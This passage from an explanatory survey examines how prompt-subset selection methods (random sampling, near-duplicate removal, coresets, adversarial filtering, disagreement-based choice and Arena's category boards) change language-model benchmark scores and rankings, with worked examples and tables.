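This method beat random sampling on 18 of the 19 benchmarks when the new models were stronger, but the average improvement was only 12.6% with 50 questions and 2.3% with 200. Doubling the number of random questions helped more. The plain average of 100 questions had an error of 3.1 points, compared with 4.0 for the corrected average of 50.

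Ling and colleagues found a milder version of the same failure. When they built subsets using older models and tested them on newer ones, random sampling had an error of 2.0 points, tinyBenchmarks 2.3 and anchor points 8.2. The three methods came in the same order when the subsets were built using low-scoring models and tested on high-scoring ones. Their own method, BestRand, had an error of 1.7 points on the newer models. It draws a random pool of prompts four times the size of the intended subset and runs five models on it. It then draws 128 random subsets from the pool and keeps the one on which the five models' average scores are closest to their averages on the whole pool. This filters out unrepresentative subsets without fitting any weights to old models, which may be why it is more accurate on new ones.

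### Choosing by the text alone

A new benchmark has no past results, so a selection method can use only the text of the questions. *LLM Benchmark Compression via Maximum Independent Set Prompt Selection on Proximity Graphs* (Kjorvezir, Djukanović and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that builds a subset with no near-duplicates. Like BenchBuilder, the program compares prompts using an embedding model. It links every pair closer than a fixed distance, then looks for the largest group of prompts in which no two are linked.

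The distance controls how many prompts remain. The researchers tried 2,558 combinations of settings on four benchmarks and compared the resulting rankings of 66 models with those from the full benchmarks. When the program linked the closest 10% or 20% of pairs, it removed 64–82% of the prompts, and the Spearman correlation with the full ranking averaged 0.97 to 0.98. When it linked 80–95% of pairs, the correlation fell to between 0.67 and 0.81. The most aggressive setting left only about 11 prompts.

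Random subsets of the same size did slightly better. The table compares them with the settings that the researchers recommend.

| Benchmark | Prompts kept | No near-duplicates | Random, average of 1,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 116 of 446 | 0.975 | 0.980 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 200 of 541 | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| MMLU-Pro | 284 of 1,000 | 0.985 | 0.992 |
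| Omni-MATH (competition mathematics) | 332 of 1,000 | 0.996 | 0.996 |

Across all the settings, the typical subset without near-duplicates matched the full ranking better than only about 16% of random subsets of its size.

A further test suggests why. The researchers paired each discarded prompt with its nearest neighbour among the prompts that were kept, then checked how often a model got the same result on both. On MMLU-Pro, the two results agreed 64.2% of the time, against 64.0% for other pairs matched on subject and difficulty. Similar wording therefore added almost no information about models' results beyond subject and difficulty, so prompts that look like duplicates may not be interchangeable in a benchmark.

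Removing near-duplicates also changes the mix of subjects, much as BenchBuilder does by drawing equally from topic clusters. Mathematics fell from 12.5% of MMLU-Pro to 6.4% of the subset, while biology rose from 5.9% to 11.7%. This helps people who want balanced coverage but makes the original ranking harder to reproduce. With so many settings available, curators could pick ones that favour a particular model, so Kjorvezir and colleagues recommend publishing the settings before any testing.

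Yao, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Coresets Before Score Sets*, got better results from text by choosing prompts that together cover the collection. Their program measures how similar each prompt is to the nearest selected prompt, adds up these similarities, and repeatedly picks the prompt that raises the total most. They applied it to 61,498 prompts from 35 benchmarks, with 18 leading models, and kept between 70 and 200 prompts.

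With 80 prompts, about two per benchmark, the overall scores were off by 5.0% of their true value, compared with 8.4% for random selection. Errors within single areas, such as coding or mathematics, were much larger, at 14.1% and 21.3%. The overall error is smaller because overestimates in one area cancel underestimates in another. The program never treats prompts from different benchmarks as similar, which helps spread the selection across benchmarks. A version without that rule also beat random selection, so the rule doesn't explain the whole gain.

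Choosing the hardest prompts was the worst method, with overall errors of 67–69%, because a coreset needs easy prompts too. These are errors in scores, so they don't show how well each method would preserve the ranking.

Pan, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *CoT-Core*, argue that the wording of a question hides the reasoning it needs. They have a language model write a step-by-step solution to each question, whether or not the solution is correct, and cluster the questions and solutions together. For example, two physics questions about different particle detectors looked unrelated, but the solutions showed that both depend on relativistic time dilation.

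They tested 100 models on subsets containing 1–20% of four benchmarks. Each cell below gives the rank correlation with the full benchmark, first for random subsets and then for reasoning-based subsets.

| Benchmark | 1% | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.904 / 0.888 | 0.975 / 0.970 | 0.985 / 0.985 | 0.990 / 0.988 | 0.992 / 0.992 |
| MMLU | 0.949 / 0.935 | 0.988 / 0.988 | 0.994 / 0.994 | 0.996 / 0.996 | 0.997 / 0.997 |
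| MMLU-Pro | 0.956 / 0.968 | 0.990 / 0.989 | 0.994 / 0.994 | 0.996 / 0.997 | 0.997 / 0.997 |
| GPQA, hardest questions | – | 0.285 / 0.433 | 0.448 / 0.584 | 0.558 / 0.565 | 0.602 / 0.601 |

Pan and colleagues also tried two methods that use only the wording of the questions. Of the four methods that need no past results, random sampling had the highest rank correlation on 1% of MMLU and on 5% of MMLU-Pro and GSM8K, and it tied for the highest on 15% of GSM8K. At the other subset sizes for these three benchmarks, its correlation was usually within 0.002 of the highest.

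The reasoning-based subsets were clearly better only on GPQA, at 5% and 10% of the benchmark's size. That version of GPQA has 198 questions, so these subsets contain about 10 and 20 questions. The advantage had almost disappeared at 15%, and the reasoning-based correlation was lower there than at 10%, so luck probably accounts for some of the advantage.

### What a high rank correlation can hide

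A rank correlation covers every model on the list, and most of the list is usually easy to order. With 66 models, the number in Kjorvezir and colleagues' study, reversing only the top five still gives a Spearman correlation of 0.999 between the old and new rankings. Kendall's tau is 0.991, because only 10 of the 2,145 pairs change order. Moving the leader down to tenth place instead gives a Spearman correlation of 0.998.

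Kjorvezir and colleagues also measured the overlap between each subset's top five models and the full benchmark's, dividing the number of models on both lists by the number on either. Sharing four of the five models gives 0.67. At the mildest setting, where the average rank correlation was 0.98, the average overlap was 0.68, so typically about one of the top five was wrong. At the most aggressive setting, the overlap was 0.29. Random subsets also changed the top five, with overlaps of 0.79 at the mildest setting and 0.31 at the most aggressive.

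The correlation also depends on which models are compared. A random set of 116 GPQA questions gave a correlation of 0.98 for the 66 models, whose accuracy on the full benchmark ranged from 17% to 80%. When the models are closer in accuracy, the same number of questions will rank them less accurately.

Yauney and colleagues compared 32 models, each with 8 billion parameters. Most scored between 27% and 40% on MMLU-Pro, and 51% of the pairs were within 5 points of each other. No method could reliably order those pairs with 25 questions. With 1,000 questions, most methods could reliably order models 2 points apart, but 21% of the pairs were closer than that.

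In that group, the middle of the ranking was less secure than the top. The leading model was more than 5 points ahead of two thirds of the others, while a model in the middle was that far from only one third. A small subset can therefore often identify a clear leader, but it is much less dependable when several models are nearly tied for first place.

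## Keeping the prompts on which models fail or disagree

Developers who want a harder test often use adversarial filtering, which discards every prompt that current models can answer. This lowers scores quickly, but it puts the models used as filters at a disadvantage, and it is as likely to keep a question with a wrong answer key as a difficult one. A related method keeps prompts on which two models disagree, and it affects the ranking differently.

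### How AFLite removes easy questions

AFLite is a filtering algorithm that researchers introduced in 2020 with WinoGrande, one of the benchmarks used to test Fluid Benchmarking. It removes questions that simple classifiers can answer using a language model's internal representation of the text. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, adapted it to filter test sets:

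1. Train the filter model on a small part of the training data, then use it to convert every question into a list of numbers.
2. Train a simple classifier to predict the right answers from those numbers, using a random part of the training questions. Do this 64 times with different random draws.
3. Give each question a predictability score, which is the share of classifiers that got it right. A classifier's answers to questions it trained on don't count.
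4. Remove every test question that scores 0.75 or more, along with the most predictable training questions, up to a fixed number.
5. Repeat with the remaining questions until a round removes fewer training questions than that number.

With most filter models, the first round alone removed more than half of the test questions, and later rounds removed far fewer.

### Writing questions that current models fail

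Developers now often skip the classifiers and run leading models on each question as its author submits it. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) describe how this worked for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 academic questions, in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. The submission system tested each question on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and also on o1-mini and o1-preview if it had no image. A question with an exact answer qualified only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could still qualify if one model got it right, to allow for a lucky guess.

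More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 qualifying questions. Expert review reduced these to 6,000 candidates, from which the organisers chose the public set and a private one. When a model reached the right answer by faulty reasoning, the organisers encouraged the question's writer to revise it, for example by changing the number of answer choices. The writers were therefore also searching for questions that these particular models would fail.

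Some developers use a milder rule. For *ARCH-B* (2026), a benchmark about architecture, a program generated 2,200 questions and kept the 1,013 that no more than two of four models answered correctly. Of these, 147 received no correct answers, 256 received one, and 610 received two. The four models therefore averaged 36% on the remaining questions, whatever their scores on the full set. People then reviewed the questions.

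### Why the filter model loses ground

Suppose models A and B each answer 60% of 1,000 questions correctly, with independent errors. If the test keeps only the 400 questions that A fails, A scores 0% and B still scores 60%, because A's failures give no information about B's. In the notation used earlier, w(x) is 2.5 on the questions A fails and 0 on the rest, so a uniform gap of zero becomes a selected gap of −60 points. Even if A had answered 70% of all the questions correctly, and so been the better model, it would still have ranked below B.

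Filtering with more models puts all of them at a disadvantage. If the rule keeps only questions that both A and B fail, both score 0%, while a third model with the same ability and independent errors scores 60%.

Shared errors narrow the gap. With independent errors, A and B would both fail 160 of the 1,000 questions. If they both fail 300 instead, B answers 100 of the 400 selected questions correctly and scores 25%. If they fail exactly the same questions, both score 0% and remain tied.

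Answering the selected questions again also helps the filter model, because language models can answer the same question differently each time. Suppose A always gets 40% of the questions right, gets another 40% right half the time, and never gets the last 20% right. Its accuracy is again 60%. A filter that selects questions A fails once keeps half of the middle group and all of the last group. When A tries the selected questions again, it scores 25%. If the filter requires two failed attempts, A's new score is about 17%.

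The same effect explains why the filter models scored above zero on Humanity's Last Exam. GPT-4o got 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 4.6% and o1 8.0%. The organisers warn that small changes near zero are not strong evidence of progress. The filter models' scores can't be compared directly with those of models outside the filter.

### Eighteen filter models on four datasets

Phang and colleagues measured how much the choice of filter model matters. They used AFLite with each of 18 models to filter four test sets, then tested all 18 models on every filtered version. The models under test were trained separately from the versions used for filtering. MNLI and SNLI test whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Cosmos QA and SocialIQA are multiple-choice tests of common sense.

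Filtering with stronger models generally produced harder tests. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI test set. After filtering with the strongest model, a large version of DeBERTa, no model scored above 45%, compared with about 33% for guessing. Scores on the two common-sense datasets fell less, and most models stayed well above chance.

Strong filters scrambled the model rankings on MNLI and SNLI. On the common-sense datasets, the better models still tended to rank higher, but the exact order changed from filter to filter.

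Models fell several places in the ranking when the filter used the same base model as they did, except for the weakest, which had little or no room to fall, and none of them rose.

The filters also selected questions that people disagreed about. Five people had labelled each MNLI question, and on average 88.5% of the labels matched the official answer. The average was 73.2% among the questions left by the strongest filter and 90.6% among those it removed in its first round. The lowest possible agreement was 60%, because the dataset included only questions on which at least three of the five people agreed. Low agreement may mean that a question is difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled, and the study could not separate these causes.

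Phang and colleagues offer a less worrying explanation for the unstable rankings. If a strong filter leaves only questions that every model has to guess, scores converge near chance and luck determines the order. On MNLI and SNLI, the scores fell between about 35% and 45%. Eighteen models spread evenly over 10 points are about 0.6 points apart, while the standard error of a 40% score on 1,000 questions is 1.5 points. Noise that large would change the order of many models with similar scores.

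Noise doesn't explain the disadvantage for related models. If noise were the only cause, models in the middle of the table should rise about as often as they fall. Scores near chance don't explain the changes on the common-sense datasets either, because most models stayed well above chance there.

Tests that people wrote to make a model fail showed a similar pattern. People writing sentence pairs for ANLI, another test set, were told immediately whether a model had answered correctly. In the second and third rounds, that model was RoBERTa-Large, which later scored clearly below chance on the pairs from those rounds, while most other models scored about at chance. Phang and colleagues draw no firm conclusion from this because they had only two target models to compare.

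### Filters built from newer models

The 2021 experiment used models with at most 1.5 billion parameters, each trained for a particular task. There is less evidence from current models, and it is less consistent.

DeepSeek R1 was not one of the models used to filter Humanity's Last Exam, and it scored 8.5%, only slightly above o1's 8.0%. Claude 4 Sonnet, released after the benchmark, scored 7.8%. If the filter had mainly selected o1's weaknesses, models not used in the filter should have done much better. The comparison is rough because R1 answered only the questions without images. Two other later models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, did much better, scoring 21.6% and 25.3%, but they may simply have been more capable.

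*JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese, includes a check for bias towards the filter models' families. Its filter kept questions that models had refused to answer, which could make related models look too safe. The researchers compared 15 models from the filter's five families with models from other families and found no systematic advantage. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Phang and colleagues' result, because they compared models built on the same base model, which are more closely related than models in the same company's family.

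A filter can also remove a flaw for one model and leave it for another. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) examines multiple-choice law questions whose answer options may give away the answer. The researchers filtered the questions until Claude Haiku 4.5 got only 20.4% right with the question hidden. GPT-5.6, which had no part in the filtering, got 51.5% right under the same conditions. The filter had removed the clues that Haiku could use but left many that a stronger model could use.

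The same study found that the filtering hurt other models more when their guesses resembled Haiku's. This is expected when models share errors, but the finding is based on 12 data points, and one of them accounts for most of the pattern. The researchers present it as something to test further.

### Why wrong answer keys survive the filter

If a question's answer key is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong, so the question passes the filter. Suppose 3% of a pool's questions have wrong keys, and the filter model fails all of these and 10% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 questions, the filter would keep 30 with wrong keys and 97 sound ones, raising the share with wrong keys from 3% to about 24%. A better filter model would raise it further. If the model failed only 3% of the sound questions, about half of the questions kept would have wrong keys.

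Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, gives the general formula:

share of wrong keys after filtering = share before × share of wrong-key questions kept ÷ share of all questions kept

Guo measured the effect on ImageNet, a collection of photographs, because people had rechecked all 50,000 labels in its validation set. Overall, 11.1% of the labels were wrong. A filter that kept only the images misclassified by one image classifier, ResNet-50, raised the share to 28%. Another filter kept the 1,892 images that all 66 of its classifiers got wrong, and 61% of those were mislabelled. Only 11% were correctly labelled pictures of a single object, which are the images a builder of hard tests would want.

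Models don't fail every mislabelled item. Guo's figures imply that ResNet-50 failed about 63% of the mislabelled images and 20% of the correctly labelled ones. All 66 classifiers failed together on about 21% of the mislabelled images but fewer than 2% of the others. Classifiers sometimes give the same wrong label as the dataset, and a language model may make the same mistake as a question's author. The 24% in the example is therefore an upper limit for those error rates. These rates come from image classifiers and could be quite different for language models.

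Checking the remaining questions by hand can prevent the problem. For ImageNet-A, people selected clear pictures of single objects after the filtering. Guo had one person label a sample without seeing the official labels, and found that about 10% of the official labels were wrong, no more than in ImageNet itself. In ImageNet-Hard, another filtered set, none of the accepted answers was correct for 32% of the images taken from ImageNet.

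Even so, correcting the labels for ImageNet-Hard's ImageNet images changed the best model's accuracy by only 1 point and moved the top ten models by at most two places. If every model is marked wrong because of a bad label, all the scores fall by the same amount and the gaps between them don't change. A bad label affects the order when some models make the same mistake as the label and get credit for it.

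The same tendency makes failure a useful sign that a question may be faulty, much like the low discrimination that Land and Bikel used to find mislabelled questions. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistical reasoning, rechecked every multiple-choice question that at most one model had answered correctly. It found two wrong answer keys among the 25 multiple-choice questions of a high-school exam and none in the other two exams with such questions. Some of the other flagged questions were just difficult, and some depended on images or earlier questions. *ARCH-B* likewise sent questions that all four models missed for manual review, because they might be difficult, ambiguous or invalid.

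### Errors in Humanity's Last Exam

If a question is submitted with the wrong answer, every model will appear to fail it, which makes the question look like a good submission. Reviewers of Humanity's Last Exam were not expected to verify each solution in full, so some of these mistakes could get through.

Even a low rate of wrong answer keys can cause a problem. About 19% of recorded attempts produced a question that went to reviewers. If 3% of attempts had wrong keys and all of those passed, about 16% of the questions sent to reviewers would have had wrong keys. This is only a rough illustration, since question writers could try several versions of one question.

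The organisers had students from leading American universities solve two samples of 200 questions, and after the first round they removed or revised questions with similar faults. They estimate a final expert disagreement rate of 15.4%. A separate review of questions in biology, chemistry and health found a rate of about 18%. That figure rose to 25%, close to what an earlier outside audit had found, when one expert's objection was enough to count a question as disputed. The organisers argue that several reviewers are necessary because one may know of an old paper that confirms an answer the others doubt. The disputed questions may therefore include some whose answers are correct.

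In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all 2,500 questions using outside experts, repeated attempts by leading models, and a final decision by their own experts. They accepted 668 questions as released, revised 1,143, and left 689 as uncertain. The revised and uncertain questions make up nearly three quarters of the benchmark, but they were not necessarily all wrong. Some revisions changed only the explanation, which doesn't affect scores, and the uncertain questions may be sound.

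One revised question was about speculative decoding, in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece. It asked for the expected acceptance rate when the same model does both jobs. The official answer was less than 1, because hardware introduces small numerical differences. In theory, both jobs use identical probabilities and the rate is exactly 1, but a model that gave that answer was marked wrong.

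The table gives accuracy on the questions without images, before and after the revisions. The last two columns cover only questions whose text or answer changed.

| Model | All, before | All, after | Revised, before | Revised, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
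| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

The overall order stayed the same, except that one tie broke. On the revised questions alone, GPT-5.2 moved from third to first. For most models, the overall gain is about 26% of the gain on the revised questions, so roughly a quarter of the questions must have changed in a way that affects scores.

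We can use that share to work out each model's accuracy on the unchanged questions. GPT-5.2 got about 40% of those right, compared with 52% of the revised ones. Grok 4.1 Fast got 24% of the unchanged questions right and 43% of the revised ones. All seven models did at least as well on the revised questions as on the rest, which suggests that many of the revised questions had passed the filter because of their faults and weren't especially difficult.

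Another possible explanation is that some of the revisions moved towards answers that models already tended to give, because Zhai and colleagues used models' answers to help find faulty questions and suggest corrections. The experts who made the final decisions treated those answers only as supporting evidence. Zhai and colleagues work at Alibaba, which also develops Qwen, but Qwen's gain was typical of the group of models.

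### Choosing prompts on which two models disagree

Selecting by disagreement treats the two models symmetrically. Suppose A answers 60% of questions correctly and B answers 50%, with independent errors. On half of the questions, exactly one of them is right, and it is A on 30% and B on 20%. If a test keeps only that half, A leads by 60% to 40%. The lead has doubled from 10 to 20 points, but it couldn't have reversed, because the discarded questions contributed nothing to it:

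gap on the selected questions = gap on all questions ÷ share of questions kept

A larger group of models also keeps the same order by recorded accuracy if the rule discards only questions that all of them get right or all of them get wrong. A new model's rank relative to the group may change, since it might have correctly answered many of the discarded questions that the whole group failed.

Without an answer key, a program can't tell which model is right, so it has to use some other sign of disagreement. In *Sample-Efficient Human Evaluation of Large Language Models via Maximum Discrepancy Competition* (2024), Feng, Ding and colleagues looked for prompts that two models answered very differently. Vision researchers had already used this method, called maximum discrepancy competition, to compare measures of image quality. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy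 Competitions* (2026) applies it to models that score other models' answers.

Feng and colleagues built a pool of 30,000 prompts for each of four areas: science, mathematics, writing and coding. Eight models answered all of them. For each pair of models, an embedding model measured how similar the two answers were in meaning. The program then repeatedly picked the prompt with the lowest value of

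similarity of the two answers + λ × similarity of the prompt to those already picked

The number λ sets how much variety counts. Without the second term, four of the ten writing prompts in one selection were about poetry.

Each of the 28 pairs of models got ten prompts in each area, and 13 volunteers chose the better answer or declared a tie. That took 280 comparisons per area, whereas judging every pair on every prompt would have taken 840,000. Adding a ninth model would take only 80 more comparisons per area. The method reduces human work, but every model still has to answer the whole pool.

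The overall ranking was close to Chatbot Arena's, with 2 of the 28 pairs in the opposite order. Feng and colleagues also compared their method, maximum discrepancy, with random selection, using seven models and only the mathematics prompts. They treated the ranking by GSM8K accuracy as correct because the prompts were derived from that benchmark. Maximum discrepancy reversed one of the 21 pairs and random selection reversed three, a small difference for a single test. But the prompts chosen by maximum discrepancy separated the models much more clearly, with ratings spread over 355 points, compared with 81 for the random prompts.

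Answers can differ in meaning without differing in quality, as two good short stories often do. A correct calculation and one with a wrong digit, meanwhile, can have almost identical embeddings. In the writing area, most of the selected prompts were open-ended requests, such as for a short story or a holiday recipe. For these, the volunteers tended to prefer longer, more detailed answers. Top-ranked GPT-4-Turbo wrote 455 words on average, and last-ranked ChatGLM3-6B wrote 221. Favouring such prompts gives a preference for length more influence than it would have on a random sample.

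The results also don't measure how often one model would beat another in ordinary use. The ten prompts chosen for a pair are 0.03% of the pool and come from its extreme end. Suppose two models are evenly matched on 99% of prompts, and A wins 80% of the time on the remaining 1%, where their answers differ most. A would win 80% of comparisons on a test drawn from that 1%, but only 50.3% across the whole pool. If B won 51% of the time on the other 99%, B would be ahead overall, but A would still win the test.

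## How rankings shifted on a leaderboard of human votes

Arena publishes one ranking from votes on all its prompts and others from votes on selected prompts. The website, models and voting procedure are the same for every ranking, and Arena randomly draws the two models that answer each prompt. Comparing the rankings is therefore close to a natural experiment on prompt selection, except that the person who types a prompt also votes on the answers, so changing the prompts also changes the voters.

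### The Hard Prompts category

Arena added the Hard Prompts category in May 2024. Llama-3-70B-Instruct checked more than a million prompts against the seven BenchBuilder criteria (Li, Chiang and Dunlap, 2024, *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena*). About 20% met at least six, the threshold for the category. The model labelled the prompts but did not judge the answers.

Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, ranked about level with GPT-4-0314 across all English prompts but well below it on the hard ones. Claude 3 Opus overtook Llama-3-70B on the hard prompts, so Llama-3-70B gained no obvious advantage from having done the labelling.

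The charts behind these findings hold GPT-4-0314 at the same score on both boards, so they show only how other models moved relative to it. If GPT-4-0314 were unusually good at hard prompts, every other model would seem to drop. GPT-4o rose slightly, so this can't be the whole explanation.

As with Arena-Hard, some prompts qualified without being very hard, such as a request for a nutrient recipe for growing lettuce in water.

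The general board wasn't a uniform sample of what people typed either. When the researchers launched the category, they also capped the most common prompts, mostly greetings, at 25 occurrences each, which removed 8.6% of the votes.

The order at the top also depended on whether Arena adjusted for style. When LMSYS (2024) introduced its adjustment for length and formatting that August, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied with ChatGPT-4o for first place on Hard Prompts and Llama-3.1-405B rose to third, though the rule for selecting prompts stayed the same.

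### Arena Expert

By November 2025, about a third of Arena's prompts counted as hard, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). That month Arena launched a stricter category, Arena Expert, which includes only 5.5% of prompts. Prompts qualify based on their specificity and the depth of reasoning they require.

Arena is less clear about whether a prompt's author must be an expert. In its changelog, it describes the category as expert-level prompts from real users, but on its help pages it describes them as "created by expert contributors". If Arena considers only the text, a hard question from anyone can qualify, but if it considers the author, it selects voters as well as prompts.

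Arena's *Studying the Frontier* compares general and expert scores for 139 models, all scoring at least 1300. It uses data from 1 December 2025 with the style adjustment applied. On Arena's scale for Bradley–Terry scores, a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1, and a 100-point lead means an expected win rate of 64%. The most striking pair was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and xAI's Grok 4.1.

| | General prompts | Expert prompts |
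|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1460 | 1545 |
| Grok 4.1 | 1465 | 1440 |
| Expected win rate for Opus 4.5 | 49% | 65% |

The two were practically tied on general prompts, so the change is better described as a tie becoming a clear lead for Opus than as a reversal. In the notation used earlier, w(x) is about 18 on expert prompts and 0 on all others. Opus's win-rate gap is −0.7 points under uniform weighting and +14.7 points under selection. The difference, 15.4 points, is Cov(w, d).

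If Opus wins 65% of the time on expert prompts and 49% overall, it wins about 48% on everything else. The two models would tie if expert prompts were about 10% of the mix. This estimate is rough because a Bradley–Terry fit uses votes against every opponent, and the overall gap is small enough to be due to chance.

Most models moved much less. The analysis included 42 thinking models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Their median change from general to expert prompts was +15 points, compared with −9 for the other 97 models. If a thinking model and another model had equal general scores, a 24-point difference on expert prompts would give the thinking model an expected win rate of about 53% on those prompts.

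Thinking may not be the cause of even that difference. Google's thinking models gained 16 points on average and its other models lost 29, but the second group includes the openly available Gemma models, which lost between 33 and 70, so the comparison is partly between Google's leading models and its lighter ones. Comparing the same model with and without thinking avoids this problem, and the result can go the other way. Opus 4.5 gained 85 points without thinking and 52 with it.

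### The top of the board in November 2026

Along with Expert, Arena introduced rankings for eight occupational fields. One of them, software and IT services, now accounts for a third of all votes on text prompts. Arena selects prompts for this category by subject, regardless of difficulty, so the results show how a different kind of selection affects the rankings of the leading models.

The table compares the general and software rankings that Arena (2026) published on 22 November. The general score for Kimi K3.1 Pro comes from *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report on the leaderboard by the Chinese technology site IT之家.

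| Model | General rank | General score | Software rank | Software score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1 | 1527 | 1 | 1549 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 2 | 1520 | 2 | 1548 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 3 | 1512 | 4 | 1541 |
| Muse Wonder | 4 | 1512 | 3 | 1545 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 | 1507 | 9 | 1534 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6 | 1504 | 6 | 1538 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (High) | 7 | 1503 | 7 | 1537 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 8 | 1502 | below 15 | – |
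| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9 | 1502 | below 15 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (High) | 10 | 1501 | 5 | 1540 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 29 | 1482 | 14 | 1528 |

The same four models lead the overall and software leaderboards. Further down, the choice of prompts matters more. Claude Fable 5.2 ranks eighth overall and outside the top 15 for software, but first on creative-writing prompts, which Arena ranks separately. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, ranks 29th overall and 14th for software.

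Some of these moves are probably noise. In September, IT之家 listed a margin of ±5 points for a model with 27,189 votes on the general board. With a third as many votes, the margin would be about ±9, and only 13 points separate fifth place from fifteenth on the software board. Kimi's move is less likely to be noise, since Kimi closed 24 points of its gap to the leader.

Selecting software prompts also brought the leading models closer together. First and fifteenth place are 34 points apart on the general board and 22 on the software board. Narrowing the set of prompts doesn't automatically separate models more sharply, although Arena promised sharper separations when it launched Expert.

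### Rankings by topic

Jung and colleagues give the most detailed breakdown by topic, using votes on 53 models from a dataset released in LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*. GPT-5 mini wrote a short description of each prompt, and a program grouped the descriptions into 400 clusters, which the researchers arranged into 53 categories with help from a stronger model. They then ranked the models within each category by win rate, excluding ties, and compared the result with the overall ranking.

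| Category | Spearman correlation with the overall ranking |
|---|---|
| Applied engineering, home maintenance, servers and storage | above 0.93 |
| Simple queries and quick facts | 0.76 |
| Web frontend | 0.70 |
| Data processing and analysis | 0.60 |

Harder questions didn't consistently change the ranking more than easier ones. Questions about engineering and servers can be demanding, yet they produced almost the same ranking as the whole pool, while quick factual questions, which are easy, produced one of the three most different rankings. A selection rule that favours technical prompts could therefore change the order a lot or hardly at all, depending on which ones it picks.

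Some Claude models did much better in data processing than they did overall. Jung and colleagues used a language model to explain the votes, and its explanation for these wins was correctness and precision with structured data. This is plausible, but the explanation was produced after the fact.

The largest single shift that Jung and colleagues found, among up to 2,800 combinations of model and category, was minimax-m1's rise to first place in mathematics. The model won 138 of its 168 decisive mathematics votes, or 82%, give or take about 6 points. Some shifts among that many combinations could look large by chance, but this one is far too large to be luck.

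Minimax-m1 ranked fourth for accuracy on problems with a definite answer, so its success with voters doesn't mean it was the best at mathematics. When only one of two answers was correct, voters chose the correct one 74% of the time. When both were correct, they picked a winner in 56% of cases. The researchers link the model's success to concise, clearly structured answers with derivations included.

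Another model, Kimi K2, fell 16 places on prompts about political and historical disputes. It took sides more often than any other model, but there is no clear evidence that this caused the fall. In the 81 decisive votes where one answer took a side, that answer won 54% of the time, which is consistent with voters having no preference either way. The sample for Kimi K2 is also small.

Small samples also affect the correlations. An average category has about 2,600 votes, which leaves roughly 70 decisive comparisons per model and a margin of error of about 12 points on each win rate, so even two samples of the same kind of prompt would not give identical rankings. Jung and colleagues adjusted the win rates for small samples and repeated the clustering with different settings. The same prompts landed in the high-divergence or low-divergence group 86% of the time, so the broad pattern doesn't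 depend on one way of defining the categories.

### Different prompts, different voters

Someone who asks Arena an expert question is more likely to be an expert, and experts may prefer different answers. In *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage*, Gu, Jeong and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 100,000 comparisons on a platform run by the data company Scale AI. They found that people's professions, and not just the topic, strongly shape which models they prefer. For the part of the study on everyday use, Scale Labs sorted users into 12 professions by the latest job title on their résumés, so the classification didn't depend on their prompts.

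Arena's data make it harder to separate voters' tastes from the kinds of prompts they write. *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025) used Arena votes to estimate how tastes differ, and found that they differ mainly over style, such as length, tone and formatting. But it inferred tastes from the prompts. If people who ask for code prefer short answers, we can't tell from its estimates whether that is because of who they are or because short answers suit code.

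The style adjustment should remove part of this difference, and Arena applied it in its expert analysis. But Arena warns that the adjustment relies on observational data and that length may correlate with quality, for example when a long answer contains the reasoning that made it correct. Adjusting for length could then penalise a model for reasoning well.

Voters' ability to judge may also change. Experts should be better at spotting wrong answers in their own field, which would make their votes more informative. But answers to hard questions are harder to check, and Jung and colleagues noticed that voters often chose wrongly on problems with complex formulas or precise calculations. Arena's published comparison doesn't separate these opposing effects.

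The change of voters is useful to a company choosing a model for its engineers, because the company wants to know what engineers prefer on engineers' prompts. It is more of a problem for the claim that difficult prompts reveal which model is better. Arena could test that claim by comparing the votes that the same people cast on expert prompts and on ordinary ones.

### Comparing scores from different boards

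Each board has its own Bradley–Terry fit, and adding the same number to every score on a board changes none of its predictions, so a model that scores 1500 on one board and 1530 on another hasn't necessarily done better on the second. Gemini 4 Carbon leads both boards in the November table, and its software score is 22 points higher than its score on the other board. IT之家 advises readers not to compare scores across boards.

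Gaps between models are safer to compare, but they can also be wider on one board than on another. Suppose expert voters favour the stronger model more consistently, and every gap grows by 20%. A model 60 points above the average then gains 12 points and one 60 points below loses 12, while the order stays the same. Thinking models tend to be newer and stronger, so this could account for some of their apparent advantage on expert prompts.

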